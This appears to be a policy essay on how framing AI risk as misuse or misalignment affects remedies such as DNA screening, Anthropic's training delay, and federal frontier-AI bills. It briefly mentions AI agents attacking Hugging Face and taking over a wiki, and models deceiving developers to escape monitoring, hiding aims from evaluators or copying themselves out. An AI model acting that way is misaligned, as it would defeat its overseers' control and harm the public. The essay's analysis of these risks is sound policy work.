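In June 2025, U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticized officials for using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the new name, because a test can already show that a model answers virology questions well, while nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover before it happens. The statement did mention looking for backdoors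 and covert behaviour, but only in systems from adversary countries.

Commentators disagreed about this change too. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under another name.

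Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026 then did more to change American priorities than the renaming had. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a remarkable shift in Washington to that announcement. Until then the White House had mostly dismissed national security concerns about AI. By October it had set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). CAISI kept its 2025 name throughout, so Washington's priorities changed a great deal without a new label. In Britain, the new label changed the institute's work only a little.

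### What the main remedies reduce and what they cost

Labels could have more effect when officials choose between remedies, because few remedies work equally well against misuse and misalignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats the two as separate engineering problems. The risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. The risk of losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

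| Remedy | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Makes it harder to obtain material for a weapon | Hinders a misaligned system that needs the same material | Paperwork and delay for laboratories; expense for small suppliers |
| Safeguards and user checks | Block or catch many malicious customers | Little, unless the developer also monitors the model's own actions | Refusals of legitimate requests |
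| Limits on open weights | Keep safeguards in force | Mixed: fewer people can retrain a model badly, but fewer can study it | Less independent research and more dependence on a few companies |
| Software repair | Leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit | Leaves a misaligned system fewer flaws to exploit | Engineers' time, especially on old equipment |
| Alignment research | Little, and it can make a model more useful to whoever controls it | Addresses the cause | Scarce researchers and computing power |
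| Outside evaluation | Finds dangerous abilities | Finds some unwanted tendencies, if evaluators have enough access | Slower releases and risk to trade secrets |
| Limits on the pace of development | Give defenders time to prepare | Give researchers time to study and correct models | Delayed benefits, and an advantage for anyone who ignores the limits |

Fear of a pandemic is the main reason for limits on open weights. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost all the AI leaders its writers question in private say their greatest worry is a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. But it also reports that the most capable closed models are much more likely to have the computing power to create something new. A ban on open weights could therefore leave the most capable models untouched and deprive outside researchers of the models they can study most freely.

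Fixing software flaws helps against any intruder, and it is worth funding even if nobody ever uses AI to attack, because ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws.

Outside evaluation could also serve both purposes, but it requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so the agency needs enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Since there are only about five frontier labs, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The White House has chosen outside auditors for now, and its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire them.

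The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports outside evaluation but doubts that it will be effective. A company could probably meet a legal requirement to report risks without revealing much. Zvi also thinks the developers that promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. Limited access matters more for misalignment than for misuse. An evaluator can measure a finished model's knowledge of virology by asking it questions, but may need to see how the company trained the model to judge whether it has learned to hide something.

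### The DNA letter

Rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence normally requires synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. These companies can screen an order by comparing it with sequences of concern and checking who the customer is. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require such screening for synthetic DNA and RNA. Quartz reports that the letter also called for sellers to keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that screening missed.

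The signatories argued that AI was weakening the knowledge barriers that had kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. But the remedy they proposed, screening, does not involve AI, and it would also have applied to a cult working without AI that had its own virologist.

Much of the regulated industry was in favour. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, and executives from two of them, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed the letter. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar had also introduced a suitable bill in February, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would exempt clearly harmless products. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's backers, called the goal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI,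 Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

Opponents of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that the cost could burden small companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. Hopkins also sees an unusual advantage, which is that foreign suppliers might adopt screening without a treaty if Congress made it a condition of selling to American customers.

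The executive branch has since moved ahead of Congress. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a workable system for federally funded science that does not cover other buyers. A terrorist who buys DNA with his own money would not be covered, so the rules so far apply mainly to the customers who least concern biosecurity experts.

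*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or desktop machines for making it would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would catch it 72% of the time. But an attacker who knew which companies did not screen would get through every time. This is why Sentinel Bio also wants policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, and why some secrecy about defences is reasonable.

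Screening would also hinder a misaligned AI system trying to obtain a pathogen, though customer checks might be less effective against a system that could invent convincing identities and pass for a legitimate buyer. Screening would not hinder a system that sought power by other means.

### The delayed training run

Five months after the DNA letter, which Amodei signed, he announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory.

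According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, which roughly match misalignment and misuse. It also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. As an experiment, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of the next one.

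That waiting period is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. If each model starts work on the next before anyone has studied it, its flaws could spread into later models faster than people can find them. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be a much more serious restriction than the 14 days Anthropic has accepted for itself. For a company that trained three new frontier models a year, 14-day waits would total six weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total half to three-quarters of the year, during which only older models could help with building new ones.

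The training delay alone will probably make little difference to when dangerous models arrive. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not stopped. The delay's value depends mostly on what Anthropic learns in those weeks and on whether others follow.

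Amodei both signed the letter and ordered the delay, so a belief about which risk deserves the stronger label cannot explain why he responded so differently. The available remedies were different. Biological weapons have a bottleneck in another industry, so AI companies could ask for regulation of it while giving up almost nothing themselves. Misalignment has no such bottleneck outside the AI companies, which have to spend their own time and money to reduce it. Even so, investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though many things can move a newly listed stock.

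The division is imperfect, because fear of misuse has also led Anthropic to make a sacrifice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse.

Amodei (2026) justified slowing down without relying on the word "existential." *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that first made the case, gave two reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted group. He warned that a more capable swarm might soon take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be catastrophic by Saeri and colleagues' threshold, but humanity would recover. The risk of a recoverable disaster in the near future was enough to support one of the most demanding remedies anyone in the industry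 has proposed.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A pause can also help keep knowledge secret. In early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, called for immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards. The call followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

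In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

The risk from research into weaknesses in encryption is almost entirely one of misuse, and officials treated it that way. Limiting who knows about a weakness reduces the number of possible attackers. But encryption protects banks, hospitals and private messages worldwide, and the people who maintain those systems cannot replace a weak method unless somebody tells them about it. A pause in the research would also slow the search for better methods. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume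 that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

Anthropic's training delay would protect people by giving researchers longer to learn about models before a more powerful one exists, while the pause the NSA requested would have done so by limiting what researchers learned. A policymaker who supports "pausing AI" in general could have either aim in mind.

### The federal bills

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three broad bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

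| Bill | How it would work | Reach against misuse | Reach against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards | Testing before customers get a model | Testing before a company uses a model internally; required human oversight; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before release, based on independent verification | The government can refuse to license a model that would help attackers | The government can refuse a model that behaves badly in tests, but a release licence may come too late for harm inside the company |
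| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Depends on how evaluators and the regulator judge a model | The same |

All three bills cover both misuse and misalignment, because they include a power to block dangerous models whatever the source of the danger. They differ in when that power applies. Attackers outside a company can misuse a model only after they get access to it, so a check before release is early enough unless someone steals the weights. A misaligned model could do harm as soon as its developer starts using it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as having models tested before internal deployment, and they call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI set limits that in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers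 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. California may act sooner. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a state proposal to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research done by AI systems.

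Narrower bills follow the division between misuse and loss of control more closely. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill on DNA sellers concerns misuse. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several that concern loss of control. One would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Another, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency develop methods for finding and controlling AI agents. Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, so here too an incident seems to have done more than a change of vocabulary to put a danger on the agenda. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban the development of superintelligence.

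A bill's definitions can affect which harms count as catastrophic and which incidents must be reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from which the original FRONTIER Act came. The draft's definition of "catastrophic risk" does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds by unsupervised agents could therefore count together, which they probably would not under California's law. But the draft's list of reportable incidents does not include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which is a warning sign of misalignment.

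### The case for putting misuse first

Misuse is easier to explain to officials than misalignment. A terrorist with a virus or a hacker in a power station is a familiar threat, and governments already have police, intelligence services and health agencies whose job is to stop such attacks. The remedies can also be useful even if the fears about AI turn out to be wrong. Screening DNA orders works against a terrorist who has never used a language model, and more secure software reduces ordinary crime. Limiting how fast AI can develop new AI has far less value if the resulting systems would have been safe anyway.

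Congress has been slow to pass laws even on familiar risks. The DNA bill had support from both parties, the leading AI companies and suppliers it would regulate, yet Congress still had not closed the gap that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Because Congress is slow with popular measures too, slow progress on a misalignment bill does not prove that legislators failed to understand it.

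A more serious objection is that a focus on misuse may crowd out work on misalignment. The best evidence for this is CAISI's 2025 list of demonstrable risks, which omitted loss of control. Officials have limited time and can easily postpone work on a danger that has no dedicated government agency. The effect is hard to measure, though, and the survey of leaders in existential security showed that some people who take misaligned takeover seriously do not want more resources for it at present.

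Rules against misuse can also build the capacity to deal with misalignment. An agency that hires people to test models for hacking skills can also ask them to test whether a model obeys its operators. Companies that secure their weights against spies also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing that would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research together (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Events in Washington fit this argument. Mythos's hacking skills first got the White House's attention, and within six months the White House's new task force was studying control of models as well.

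Capacity shared between misuse and misalignment work has limits. A test that measures dangerous knowledge will not reveal a hidden aim, and staff who know biology or network security may not know how to look for one. A regulator that treats misuse as the whole problem might also not check a model until it reaches customers. Shared capacity helps with misalignment only if someone has the authority and the instructions to use it for that purpose.

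### Secrecy and the power of a few companies

Security agencies know how to keep secrets, which is useful when the secret is a flaw in an encryption method or the name of a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. Secrecy is less useful for misalignment, where progress depends on outsiders finding mistakes that a company has missed or doesn't want to disclose. If a government classified incidents like the takeover of the German wiki as matters of national security, independent researchers might never learn of them.

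Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a related concern when Britain renamed its institute. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear military AI systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A government that hopes to buy or promote a company's products has a reason to want good evaluation results, though the agreement does not show that the institute went easy on Anthropic, and its report on the company's model suggests that it did not.

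Licences, user checks and limits on open weights could also leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this complaint about Amodei's November proposals, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then keep others out. He added that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but had not discussed how to align the officials who would control the off switch.

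There is some reason to suspect self-interest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought the bill might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that it put the company's business interests ahead of its stated fears. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was asking for lighter rules for itself, which is a different complaint from Le Pogam's. Both complaints are reasons for legislators not to let developers draft the law.

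Policies against misaligned AI can concentrate power, as policies against misuse can. Limits on the pace of development could keep the current leaders ahead, and a ban on superintelligence would need a government strong enough to enforce it on everyone. Of the remedies in the table, DNA screening, software repair and published alignment research do the least to strengthen the leading AI companies, because others can carry them out or use the results.

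### Objections to existential language

Some sceptics think that talk of existential risk has distorted priorities from the start. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed policymakers' move away from the subject at that year's AI summit in Paris, arguing that money and attention were limited and other harms were more urgent. It still accepted that misalignment was a real problem in current models, that work on it should continue, and that this work might later help with more distant dangers.

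Existential risk may still be a poor guide to this year's budget, but the Brookings argument that there is plenty of time has become much weaker. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

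Strong language can also drive officials away. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech that introduced the AI Security Institute, rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and then discusses the need to reduce AI's risks. The word "security" may have let a government that wanted economic growth address those risks without sounding grim. WLRN reported that in September 2026 President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A month later his administration had a task force studying whether people could keep control of AI models.

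Others object that the strong language has led to remedies that are too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar responds to Amodei's proposals by arguing that a system too powerful for humans to control should be banned. Someone who accepts that premise will find it hard to defend a six-week delay as adequate. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes companies can build them safely. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this last belief without explaining it.

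In Noahpinion's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Noah Smith questions whether policy should start from the cause of the harm, suggesting that it may be secondary whether lone individuals, doomsday cults or AI agents release an engineered virus. He is largely right about vaccines, clean air and DNA screening, since they work on the virus regardless of who releases it. But the question matters to a legislator deciding whether to check an AI company's customers, its models or both.
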